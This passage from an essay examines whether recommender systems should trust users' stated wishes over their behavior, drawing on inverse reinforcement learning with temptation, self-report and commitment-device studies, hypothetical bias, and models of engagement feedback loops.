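Defenders of endorsed values have a better reply, which is that endorsed values have to survive reflection, and Huck reflected badly. He never thought to question what his society treated as common sense. If he had, he would presumably have stood by his friend Jim. This seems right, but it means relying on what Huck would say after thinking he hasn't done, and someone has to guess what that is. The best clue is how he treats Jim, so behavior still matters as evidence of what a person would endorse.

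Huck wasn't lying about his principles, so none of this supports the strict rule. But it complicates Ana's case. She may feel guilty about her three hours of television because she thinks serious people don't watch it. If she spends those hours on the sofa with her sister, she might, on reflection, be sorry to lose them.

### Whether there is a settled preference to find

That reply assumes that Ana would reach a definite conclusion if she reflected. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that she would. They criticize economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They argue that these economists picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell,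 and that psychology gives no support for such an agent.

They imagine Joe in a cafeteria, where he takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then give him the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and every published fact about nutrition. This SuperReasoner, as they call him, knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and what the fruit would do for his health. But they know of no formula that must settle how much health a given pleasure is worth, so his reasoning may leave the question open. If it does, he makes no error by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, and he has no hidden preference for anyone to recover.

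In Read and van Leeuwen (1998), workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch. Their appetite when choosing affected even a plan for the following week. Similarly, Ana might ask for one hour next Thursday if the recommender prompts her at breakfast, and two if it prompts her at ten at night. Her answer at breakfast would then depend on context too, and would not be special evidence of what she really wants.

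The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we don't need to assume an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health matters more to him than sweets. Infante and colleagues, in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), answer that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might equally have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which preference is truly his may not help, since his answer could also depend on the context.

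*The Econ within or the Econ above* proposes another way to do without the inner agent, based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the odd psychology. But a learner can't work out from coherence alone which attitude should give way, because Ana could become coherent either by watching less or by giving up her wish to watch less.

A more practical reply is to check whether the person still endorses the value when the context changes. If Ana asks at breakfast for one hour, asks again at ten with an episode running, and asks again the next day, then she endorses the same thing in every context but fails to do it. Infante and colleagues nearly concede such cases when they say that a model with two competing systems is "perhaps reasonable" for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Their objection is therefore strong for mild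 wishes that come and go, but much weaker for a long struggle.

It is also an objection to relying on behavior. If Joe's choices depend on the display, Ana's probably depend on autoplay, and the three hours in her log don't reveal a settled preference either.

### Putting probabilities on the explanations

*Hypocrisy as Either Deception or Akrasia* (2019) argues that everything people call hypocrisy is either deception about one's beliefs or a failure of will to live up to sincere ones. A learner built on the third view assigns probabilities to both explanations and to more innocent ones, such as false beliefs, and revises those probabilities with new evidence.

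Evans and colleagues showed in 2016 how part of this could work. Their learner compares many possible people and asks how well each would explain the observed behavior:

1. Each possible person has utilities, which are numbers for how much she likes each outcome.
2. She may be prone to temptation. A reward *d* steps away then counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value to her, where a larger *k* means a stronger pull toward the immediate.
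3. If she is prone to temptation, she may or may not see it coming. A *Naive* person assumes she will rank her options later as she does now. A *Sophisticated* person correctly predicts that she won't.
4. She has beliefs, which may be false, such as a 90% confidence that a certain shop is open. She plans according to these beliefs and updates them when she sees the shop.
5. She usually takes the action that looks best to her, with some randomness. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power α times its expected utility, so α = 0 means pure chance and a very large α means she almost never slips.
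6. The learner multiplies the prior probability of each possible person by the probability that she would have acted as observed. After rescaling, the results are the new probabilities.

The main example is a person walking through a small grid of streets to get lunch, with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop to choose from. She passes the nearer branch, heads for the café, and then goes into the second donut shop on the way. This looks foolish whichever food she prefers, because someone who simply wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer branch.

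Temptation explains it. Suppose a donut is worth 10 to her, the café meal is worth 27, and *k* is 1. One donut shop is three steps from the start, the other is four, and the café is six.

| Where she is | Value of the nearest donut | Value of the café meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 = 2.5 | 27/7 ≈ 3.9 |
| One step before the second donut shop | 10/2 = 5 | 27/4 ≈ 6.8 |
| At the door of the second donut shop | 10/1 = 10 | 27/3 = 9 |

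She sticks to her plan until she reaches the door, then goes in. A Sophisticated walker with the same tastes would predict this. If an eight-step detour avoids the second shop, the café is worth 27/9 = 3 to her by that route, more than the 2.5 of the nearest donut, so she takes the detour.

The learner applies this reasoning in reverse. If the walker is Naive and not very random, the café meal must be worth more than 17.5, or she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop. It must also be worth less than 30, or she would have walked past the door. So she prefers the café, even though she ate a donut.

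A rival explanation is that she didn't know the nearer branch was open. The detour is also ambiguous if it leads past a noodle shop that turns out to be closed, because she may have been avoiding donuts or may have wanted noodles. The learner keeps both possibilities and infers a taste for noodles only to the extent that she is likely to have thought the shop was open.

#### How the learner compared with human judges

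Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two earlier trips suggesting that the walker liked the café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 31 people wrote their own explanations of the donut walk and 40 wrote explanations of the detour, without knowing what the walker liked or believed. In each case, their three leading explanations matched the learner's. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation, which fits the walks only within a narrow range of utilities.

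The last test is the closest to Ana's situation. Over three trips, the walker ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The learner gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a version that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and could only treat the café trip as random. Of 50 human judges, 54% said she preferred the café.

That agreement is weaker than it looks. With 50 judges, 54% is 27 people, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The percentages also measure different things, one a learner's confidence and the other the share of people who gave an answer. Matching human judges shows only that the learner interprets behavior somewhat as people do. The walker was a drawing on a grid, so nobody could check what she actually preferred. Evans and colleagues named more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgment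 as priorities for later work.

#### Adding what people say

This was an early result, and the learner receives no statements from the walker. But a learner can treat a statement as one more observation. Suppose it starts with even odds between two possibilities, that Ana wants three hours or that she wants one but gives in. Suppose also that 60% of people who want one hour would ask for one, as would 20% of people who want three. When Ana asks for one hour, the probability that she means it rises from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. The strict rule is equivalent to giving weakness of will a starting probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. How far the estimate should then move also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

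Probabilities don't determine which preferences a learner should serve, though. Even if it were certain that Ana gives in to temptation every night, the learner's designer would still have to decide whether to serve the one hour or the three. Evans and colleagues make the choice a defender of endorsed values would make. They count the walker's utilities before discounting as her true preferences, which is why their learner favors the café.

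Later work has taken up several of the missing pieces. A year afterward, Armstrong and Mindermann's proof showed how much such a learner depends on the kinds of planning its designer allows for. Krasheninnikov and colleagues combined what a person says with what she does, and Anwar and colleagues extended the treatment of temptation to recommender systems. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) question the idea of a fixed target. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values, and argue that AI systems help to shape them. A year of recommendations may change Ana's tastes, whereas the walker's stay the same however many donut shops she passes.

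### Where the three views part

Much of the dispute depends on how often people in Ana's position mean what they say. If most statements that behavior contradicts are insincere, a learner loses little by relying on behavior, and even carefully estimated probabilities will give results close to those of the strict rule. But if most are sincere, the rule will usually discard good evidence when it applies.

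Serving Ana three hours a night may also strengthen the habit she wants to break. A defender of endorsed values may see this as the worst thing about the rule, while someone who thinks she wants the three hours has no reason to mind. If Ana loses the system's help by admitting to a lapse, she also has a reason to be less candid about the next one. A supporter of the strict rule could accept all of these effects if it blocked enough manipulation, which depends on whether the people with the most to gain from lying are the ones whose behavior contradicts what they say.

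## Whether statements that behavior contradicts are sincere

Nobody has measured what share of the gaps between words and behavior are lies. Ana's viewing log shows what she watched and her settings show what she typed, but neither shows whether she meant it. Researchers have had to study this indirectly, mostly outside recommender systems, in settings such as gyms, banks and surveys about prices.

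### Students who overstated their exercise

Brenner and DeLamater (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Survey Self-Reports*, compared what students told them about exercise with the entry records of campus gyms. In February 2014 they invited 1,200 randomly chosen undergraduates at a large Midwestern university and promised $50 to those who finished. They picked the month because cold weather keeps exercise indoors, where students have to scan an ID card at the door. The 285 students who completed every step did the following:

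1. They filled in a web survey of about 20 questions on daily life. Among other things, it asked on how many of the past seven days they had worked out, and on how many of those days they had used campus facilities.
2. For the next five days, they sent a text message whenever they began a new activity, whatever it was.
3. They let the researchers look up their gym entries for both periods.

| Days of exercise at campus gyms | What students reported | What the entry records showed |
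|---|---|---|
| Web survey, past seven days | 1.74 | 1.08 |
| Text messages, next five days | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The students' survey answers overstated their exercise by 61%. When the same students texted reports of their days as they went along, their accounts came so close to the records that chance could explain the difference. Brenner and DeLamater (2014), in *Social Desirability Bias in Self-reports of Physical Activity*, had already found this contrast when they randomly assigned each student to one method or the other. It doesn't prove that the students were generally honest, since rounding a number up is easier than inventing a trip to the gym and texting someone about it.

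The survey also asked students to rate how important exercise was to them, from 0 to 10. It asked the same about being a student, a family member and so on, which helped hide the study's purpose. Students who claimed more gym days than they had rated exercise about as highly as students whose claims were accurate, to within roughly half a point. Students who hadn't exercised but said they had gave it clearly higher ratings than students who admitted they hadn't.

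Brenner and DeLamater think such overstatement occurs because people answer as who they want to be. A student asked on how many days she worked out hears a question about whether she is the kind of person who works out. If she values exercise but didn't go to the gym, she can still affirm that value on the form, which takes far less time than a workout. Brenner and DeLamater consider such answers meaningful, even though they are easy to give. The usual explanation, that people want to impress whoever is asking, fits a web form badly because there is no interviewer to impress.

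If they are right, the student's number is false, but she does care about exercise. A fitness app should take her attendance from the door records and treat her inflated claim as some evidence that she would like to go more often. An app that followed the strict rule would discard that evidence along with the false number.

This evidence is weakened by the fact that students also reported the importance ratings themselves. A student who overstates her gym visits to look good would presumably overstate her rating too, so she would match the real exercisers whether or not she cared about exercise. The ratings do carry some information. Among students whose texting instructions didn't mention exercise, each extra point nearly doubled the odds that a student would text about working out. But that shows only that the ratings are informative for students in general, not that they are informative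 for those who overstated their visits.

Another result fits the identity explanation less well. For half the students, the texting instructions also said that the researchers were especially interested in exercise. Among students who had rated exercise near zero, this raised the estimated chance of texting about any exercise from almost nothing to about 25%. It made no detectable difference among those who had rated it highly. Brenner and DeLamater had expected the opposite, and suggest that the indifferent students had absorbed the norms of a university that prizes fitness. That may be so, but people who start exercising once they learn that a researcher is interested look like people who want to make a good impression.

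### Telling a lie from a mistake

Body weight offers a cleaner test, because researchers can put people on a scale. Burke and Carman (2016), in *You Can Be Too Thin (But Not Too Tall)*, model someone who knows her weight and is torn between telling the truth and giving a respectable answer. Let T be her true weight, M the socially approved weight and R the weight she reports. She chooses R to minimize

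α(R − T)² + β(R − M)²,

where α is how much she minds being inaccurate and β is how much she minds missing the norm. Her best answer is a weighted average of the two:

R = (αT + βM)/(α + β).

If a woman weighs 180 pounds, the norm is 150 and she cares four times as much about accuracy as about matching the norm, she reports 174. The model predicts that people above the norm will understate their weight, that people below it will overstate theirs, and that the error will grow with distance from the norm. Burke and Carman found this pattern in a large American health survey in which people report their weight and are then weighed. They describe the bias as mild to moderate. Some very heavy people may not have known their weight, but ignorance didn't explain the pattern over most of the weight range.

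If the model is right, these people come closer to lying than the students do, because they know the true figure and give another. But the lies are small, and each answer still depends on the true figure. A learner that ignored every answer six pounds off would lose more information than one that corrected for the difference.

Burke and Carman also recount experiments by DeAndrea and colleagues that show how to separate the two causes. When college students weighed themselves before reporting their weight, their answers became much more accurate, which points to ignorance. Answers also became less distorted when students knew beforehand that someone would weigh them afterwards, which points to shading, or at least to carelessness that students could correct when they expected a check. Only about 150 students took part, so the experiments are better evidence that both causes exist than of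 how large each one is.

Wishes can't be measured directly, though, so a researcher can't tell Ana that they will check afterwards whether she really wanted one hour. The researcher can instead offer her a way to hold herself to one hour, at some cost, and see if she accepts.

### Offers that would cost a liar money

Economists call such an offer a commitment device. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested one with Green Bank, a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Marketers visited 710 clients, asked each to set a savings goal and offered an account that restricted withdrawals. Clients couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, except in emergencies. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only added feature.

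Of the 710 clients offered a locked account, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings in the group that received the offer had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a group that the bank left alone, or about 80% of what clients had held at the start. Some of that difference could come from the visit itself. Another group got the same visit and talk about goals but no locked account, and the average difference from that group was too noisy to distinguish from zero. However, clients with the offer were 5.6 percentage points more likely than that group to have increased their savings at all. When 110 of the locked accounts reached their chosen dates, clients left the money in 109 of them. Some of this may be inertia, but people who had only been humoring a marketer would probably have taken their money back.

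Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) then worked with the same bank on smoking, a harder habit to change. Bank staff approached smokers in the street and offered some of them a contract. Smokers who signed put at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, into an account and could add more over six months. They then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, the bank returned their money without interest. If they failed, it gave the money to charity.

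Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed. By the end, their balances averaged about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. In a surprise test at twelve months, when nobody had money at stake, smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who hadn't. That is an increase of over a third on the comparison group's pass rate, which was between 9% and 15%, depending on how one counts people who didn't take the test. The contract therefore helped some people do what they had said they wanted to do.

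#### Why a liar would decline

Let V be what quitting is worth to a smoker, and let *g* be how much the contract raises her chance of quitting. Let D be her deposit and *f* her chance of failing the test. Signing is worth it if

*g* × V > *f* × D.

For a smoker who only pretends to want to quit, V is zero or less, so she can only lose by signing, unless she badly wants to impress the bank's marketer. A smoker who signs and keeps paying in therefore gives better evidence that she wants to quit than one who only says so. The evidence is imperfect because the opening deposit was small and people can have other reasons to sign up. One man told the researchers he had first signed up to save for his wife's medicine, and some clients with locked savings accounts may have wanted to keep the money away from relatives.

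Smokers who declined the offer were not necessarily lying when they said they wanted to stop. About 73% of the smokers who got the offer had said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives. The percentages that Giné and colleagues report for signers and decliners imply that only about one in eight of these people signed. Even among smokers who wanted to stop right away, fewer than one in five signed.

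But the inequality also fails for many sincere smokers. A woman who desperately wants to quit but expects to fail has a high *f*, and if she doubts that the contract would help, she also has a low *g*, so she should decline. Others may distrust the bank or have no money to spare. In the first two rounds of the trial, the bank randomly chose which smokers would get weekly visits to collect their deposits. The rest had to bring the money to a branch. The published counts imply that just over 20% of those offered visits signed the contract, compared with 4% of the others. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was five times as sincere as the other, so many people must have refused because of the inconvenience or the lack of a regular visitor's encouragement.

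Giné and colleagues point out that smokers who declined the offer were about as likely to have quit a year later as smokers who never got it. The similar rates suggest, but only weakly, that most decliners weren't just pretending to want to quit. Signers were about a tenth of the group, so even if all the smokers keenest to quit had signed, removing them would barely have lowered the quit rate among the rest.

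#### Noise and broken commitments

Accepting an offer is also imperfect evidence that someone wants to change. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered people contracts that rewarded them only if they went to the gym often, and others that rewarded them only if they stayed away. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. No single wish about exercise explains both choices. Some of these people were probably confused, or were agreeing to whatever the researchers offered. The take-up figures of 28% and 11% in the Philippine trials may therefore include people with no settled wish to change. Neither trial made the opposite offer, which would have revealed them.

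*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2015) reports another trial on Mindanao, in which 913 people each drew up a savings plan with a goal, a date and regular installments. Half could then make the plan binding by setting their own penalty for missed payments, and 27% of them did. Of those, 55% defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Four in five had picked the smallest penalty allowed. Almost everyone either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. John argues that ordinary bad luck would not produce this pattern, and that many clients had chosen a commitment too weak to keep them saving.

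The earlier trials had similar failures. Half the locked savings accounts received no deposit after the first, and 66% of the smokers who signed failed the test at six months. It is much easier to believe that these people meant what they said and overrated their willpower than that they paid a day's wage to deceive a bank that gained nothing from their promises. The strict rule would count every one of these failures as a lie, even though the person had committed money to the promise.

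John also found that people who were more aware of their own temptations were more reluctant to commit, though they defaulted less when they did. Using these offers as a test of honesty would therefore miss some sincere people who know their weakness best. Save More Tomorrow is a pension plan in which workers pledge part of their future raises but can withdraw at any time. It binds them much less, so accepting it is weaker evidence that they mean what they say.

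### What people say they would pay

Exaggeration is best documented in what people say they would pay. Economists often ask people how much they would pay for a clean lake or a new product to learn what it is worth to them, and sometimes compare the answers with real payments. When the stated amount is higher than the real one, they call the difference hypothetical bias.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found that the median ratio of stated to actual value was only 1.35 in 83 comparisons from 28 studies, though a few ratios were very large. People are commonly believed to overstate by a factor of two or three. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* used 462 observations from 87 studies and found a factor of two. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to spend* (2018), a university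 summary of a still larger review, gives the same figure. The estimates needn't conflict, because a few very large ratios can pull the average well above the median.

Even a factor of two doesn't show how many people exaggerate. Suppose everyone would really pay $10. The average answer is $20 whether everyone doubles the figure or nine people in ten answer accurately and the tenth says $110. The ratio measures the gap across a whole group, but applying the strict rule means accusing each person in it of lying.

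Nor does the ratio tell us why they exaggerate. Some of it may be strategic. A person who thinks that a high answer will get the lake cleaned at someone else's expense has a reason to give one. But the person may also have forgotten her other bills, or be guessing about something she has never bought. The remedies that work give some idea of the mix. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, reviewed 131 studies and found that several adjustments shrink the excess:

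- Cheap talk warns people, before they answer, that respondents tend to overstate.
- Consequentiality means persuading people that their answers will affect what happens.
- A certainty follow-up asks people how sure they are, so that researchers can discount the doubtful answers.

The warning in cheap talk could shame a liar into honesty, so its success is weak evidence by itself about whether people were sincere. But Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that cheap talk works better with a reminder of the person's budget and of the other things she could buy. A liar already knows she has other bills, so the reminder should mainly help someone who wasn't thinking about them. Asking people how certain they are also helps, because some who say yes aren't sure and are willing to admit it when asked.

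The results also differ when researchers ask how much money people would accept to give something up. Someone who exaggerates for advantage should ask for too much, just as she might offer too much for the lake. *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept* (2021) examined 86 comparisons from 21 studies and found that most had either no hypothetical bias or a less severe one. The question's bad reputation seems to come from one unusual study. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people routinely exaggerate for advantage when answering such questions, although they have little to gain from doing so when the sale is imaginary.

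Stated prices are also forecasts, while Ana's one hour is a wish, so these ratios are a poor guide to how often people like her lie.

### How many gaps could be lies

The savings trial with penalties puts an upper limit, though a high one, on the share of gaps between words and behavior that are lies. Of every 100 people who drew up a plan to save, about 27 made it binding, and 15 of those defaulted. If those 15 were sincere, and the other 73 all lied about wanting to save and didn't save, there would be 88 gaps, and 73 of them, or 83%, would be lies. If half the people who committed were only noise, as the gym contracts suggest is possible, the limit rises to about 92%. The same reasoning about smokers who said they wanted to quit someday also gives roughly 92%. These trials also don't rule out that everyone who declined to commit was sincere.

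The trials alone are consistent with almost any answer, so we also have to consider people's motives. The ceiling would be right only if most people lied to a stranger about wanting to save or quit, with nothing to gain except the stranger's approval. Some surely do, but it is hard to believe that most do, especially since a weekly visit was enough to get many who had refused to change their minds and sign. The right-hand column below is a judgment based on such considerations, not a measurement.

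| Kind of statement | Share of gaps the evidence allows to be lies | More likely share |
|---|---|---|
| A wish to change a habit, with little to gain by stating it | None to about nine in ten | Under a quarter |
| A report of one's own exercise or weight | Probably some, but not all | A minority, and mostly small exaggerations |
| A price one would pay | None to nearly all | A minority |
| A claim that wins a job or avoids a punishment | None to all | Possibly most |

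Ana's request belongs in the top row as long as nobody rewards her for making it. If the guess in that row is about right, the strict rule would be wrong about people like her at least three times in four. The rule is most likely to be right in the bottom row, but that row also has the least evidence, because none of these studies paid people to say they held a value and then checked whether they did.

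A better study could do that with a recommender. The researchers would invite people who watch about three hours a night to request a limit, and would decide at random whether a request for one hour earns a free month of service. Suppose 60% ask for one hour with the reward and 45% without it. Then at least a quarter of the rewarded requests (15 of every 60) came from people who asked because of the reward. The 45% may include some liars too, so the researchers would next offer that group, for a small fee, a lock that ends the evening's viewing after an hour. They would also offer a pointless lock to measure noise. They would then repeat the useful offer at ten at night with an episode running, since a person who pays for the lock even then is very unlikely to be pretending.

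## How following behavior entrenches habits people want to change

If people in Ana's position usually mean what they say, the strict rule misjudges most of them, and the mistake grows because the recommender helps produce the behavior it learns from. It serves Ana what she already watches, which strengthens her habit. Her viewing record then moves further from her stated wish, making the wish look even less believable. If the mistake stayed the same size, it might do little harm, since serving Ana her usual three hours would leave her no worse off than before.

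### Ten months of Ana's evenings

A small calculation shows how this could go. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real person.

Let h be the hours Ana watches each evening this month, and e the hours the recommender aims at when it sets autoplay and chooses how much to suggest. Suppose that each month her viewing moves half the way from h toward e, and that temptation adds another 0.1 hours, or six minutes. Next month she watches

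h + 0.5(e − h) + 0.1.

Ana's request for one hour is far outside the strict rule's half-hour tolerance, so the recommender ignores it and e equals h. The middle term is then zero, leaving only temptation. Ana goes from 3 hours to 3.1, then 3.2, and reaches 4 hours after ten months.

Now suppose her words have a weight of 0.4 and there is no tolerance limit. In the first month, the recommender's target is 2.2 hours. Her viewing falls by 0.4 hours toward that target, temptation adds back 0.1, and she watches 2.7 hours.

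| Month | Strict rule | Weight of 0.4 on her stated hour |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Eventually | Still rising | 1.5 |

Ana settles at 1.5 hours because, at that level, the recommender pulls her down by 0.1 hours a month and temptation pulls her up by the same amount. In general, she settles at 1 + 0.2/w hours, where w is the weight on her words. Even a weight of 0.1 would hold her at three hours. The hours in the strict rule's column would keep rising until something outside the rule, such as Ana's need for sleep, limited them.

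The cut-off also makes Ana's progress fragile. Suppose she has got down to 1.5 hours a night. Her request for one hour is just within the tolerance, so the recommender uses it and she stays where she is. Then she catches flu and watches 1.6 hours a night for a month. The difference is now 0.6 hours, so the recommender discards her request, and her viewing climbs by six minutes a month from then on. Without a cut-off, the effect of that month would fade and she would drift back to 1.5 hours. She could keep her request usable by asking for a smaller change than she wants, but she would then be misreporting her goal.

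Suppose instead that Ana lied, saying she wanted one hour of television when she really wants three, perhaps to look disciplined. A recommender that gives her words a weight of 0.4 brings her to the same 1.5 hours. If temptation doesn't affect her, it brings her down to one hour, while the strict rule would have left her at three. Believing her therefore leaves her with 1.5 to 2 hours less television every evening than she wants.

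That is a real loss, but she can end it by asking for three hours. Getting back would take about six months at the pace assumed here, though in practice she could just search for the next episode. A sincere Ana who is watching four hours under the strict rule can't fix her problem by asking, because repeating her request changes nothing.

### Signs of the loop in real use

The calculation assumes that this month's viewing affects next month's. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) gives evidence for this from a 2020 experiment. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, some earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%.

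Six weeks after the payments stopped, these people were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group, roughly a fifth of the reduction seen during the payments. If using less now makes it easier to use less later, then using more now presumably makes it harder. People don't seem to allow for this. *Digital Addiction* (2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reported that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their own self-control problems.

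The recommender's response is the other half of the loop. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied an attempt by one of China's largest short-video platforms to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips telling viewers that it was late. For a week in 2022, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed.

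Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. When those users responded to the reminders to stop watching, the system learned what would keep them watching and showed them more of it.

Luo and colleagues describe this as the system discovering an existing demand and correcting its picture of its users. They may be right, but the usage logs don't show whether people still watching celebrity videos at 3 a.m. were glad about it the next day, and the platform had started the campaign because it thought many of them weren't.

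Some systems influence their users less. In the news app that *When Exposure Is Not Attention* audited, only about 11% of clicks were on articles in the reader's recommendation list for that day, compared with 9% expected by chance. Readers also reached articles through headlines, category tabs and notifications. A recommender like that could base its recommendations entirely on behavior without doing much to entrench it. Ana's case is closer to the short-video platform, where the next item starts automatically.

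### Why a well-meaning platform can still do harm

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that cares only about its users' welfare and still serves them badly, because it takes their behavior as evidence of what they want. The paper argues that the problem would therefore exist even if platforms didn't earn more when people watch more.

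Their example is a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call system 1 and system 2. The user watches a stream of items, say short videos:

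1. With probability p, a video appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content.
2. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.
3. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each video until it has had enough. After each video, there is a probability q that it still wants more.
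4. Each video also takes up time that would be worth W if spent on something else.
5. The reflective self decides whether to open the app in the first place. It knows how the impulsive self will behave, and it stays away if the visit would do more harm than good.

The average session then has two parts. The user watches 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) more after she has had enough. Her welfare from the visit is

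(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term is the gain from the videos she wanted, and the second is the time she loses to the rest. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75, so that she always wants four videos, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness, p | Videos watched | Videos wanted | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
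| 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that can observe only session length, and believes that longer sessions mean happier users, will choose p = 0.8, which gives the longest sessions but no welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with exactly zero welfare. If the platform raises moreishness any further, she stops coming, which is how the model accounts for heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

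The platform could instead have found videos that hold her interest for longer. With p = 0 and q = 0.875 she also watches eight videos, but she wants all eight and her welfare is 8. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell which kind of improvement it has made.

Engagement can mislead in two ways. Content can be moreish, meaning that it makes people want more, or it can take longer to deliver less, as when a series of ten instructional videos is used where one short video would have been enough.

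Engagement is still a good guide when neither problem is serious. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, then maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best outcome available. Let α be the highest moreishness of any content on offer, let every item's average value lie within β of some typical value v₀, and let T be the session length at the user's best outcome. Her loss from engagement-maximizing is then at most

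2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

If α and β are both 0.05, a typical value is 2 and the best session is four videos, the loss is at most about 0.5 out of a possible total of about 4. A recommender for cookery lessons or birdsong recordings could probably rely on behavior safely.

To find out which situation a platform is in, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, among other things, asking users how much time they want to spend and comparing the answers with the log. At p = 0.8 in the table, a user would say she wants four videos but watch eight. The difference of four equals p/(1 − p), so a designer can use it to work out that p = 0.8. The strict rule treats that difference as evidence that she lied, but in the model everyone tells the truth, and the difference measures how hard it is to stop watching the feed. A designer who discards it loses the best available warning that engagement is no longer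 a good guide.

They don't recommend minimizing the difference, since a user who never opens the app has no unwanted viewing either. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, and someone who thinks Ana's evening choices are what she wants would reject that assumption. On the other hand, the model leaves out habit. Past sessions don't make future ones more tempting, so the harm it describes is in addition to the gradual monthly increase in Ana's example.

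### Recommending what people wish they wanted to read

Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a theory but did not test it on users. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran an early experimental test in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train two sets of models, one to predict actual preferences and one to predict ideal ones.

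They then recruited 6,488 new people. Each reacted to 42 of the posts and got one recommendation from the remaining ten articles. Some got the article they would actually want most, some the one they would ideally want most, and some a random one. Both types of personalized recommendation beat the random one on every measure.

For many people the two models would have picked the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 for whom the picks differed. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity paternity scandal. Everyone eventually read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to, so the ratings don't come only from people who were drawn to it.

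| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month (own figure) | 1.84 | 2.19 |

People clicked less on the recommendations they ideally wanted and enjoyed them less, but thought that they had gained more from them.

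Someone who trusts behavior over statements could object that "I feel better off" is also a statement. Anyone who doubts Ana's stated hour should doubt this for the same reason, because saying that an article on pensions did you good takes no effort and sounds respectable. The only behavior in the experiment was clicking, and the clicks pointed to the opposite conclusion.

The other results answer this only in part. Participants admitted that the finance article was duller, although people who cared mainly about looking serious could have claimed to enjoy it too. This suggests that participants were distinguishing enjoyment from benefit rather than praising whatever reflected well on them. Their answers about paying and coming back are statements about imaginary purchases and future visits, not observed behavior, and people tend to overstate what they would pay.

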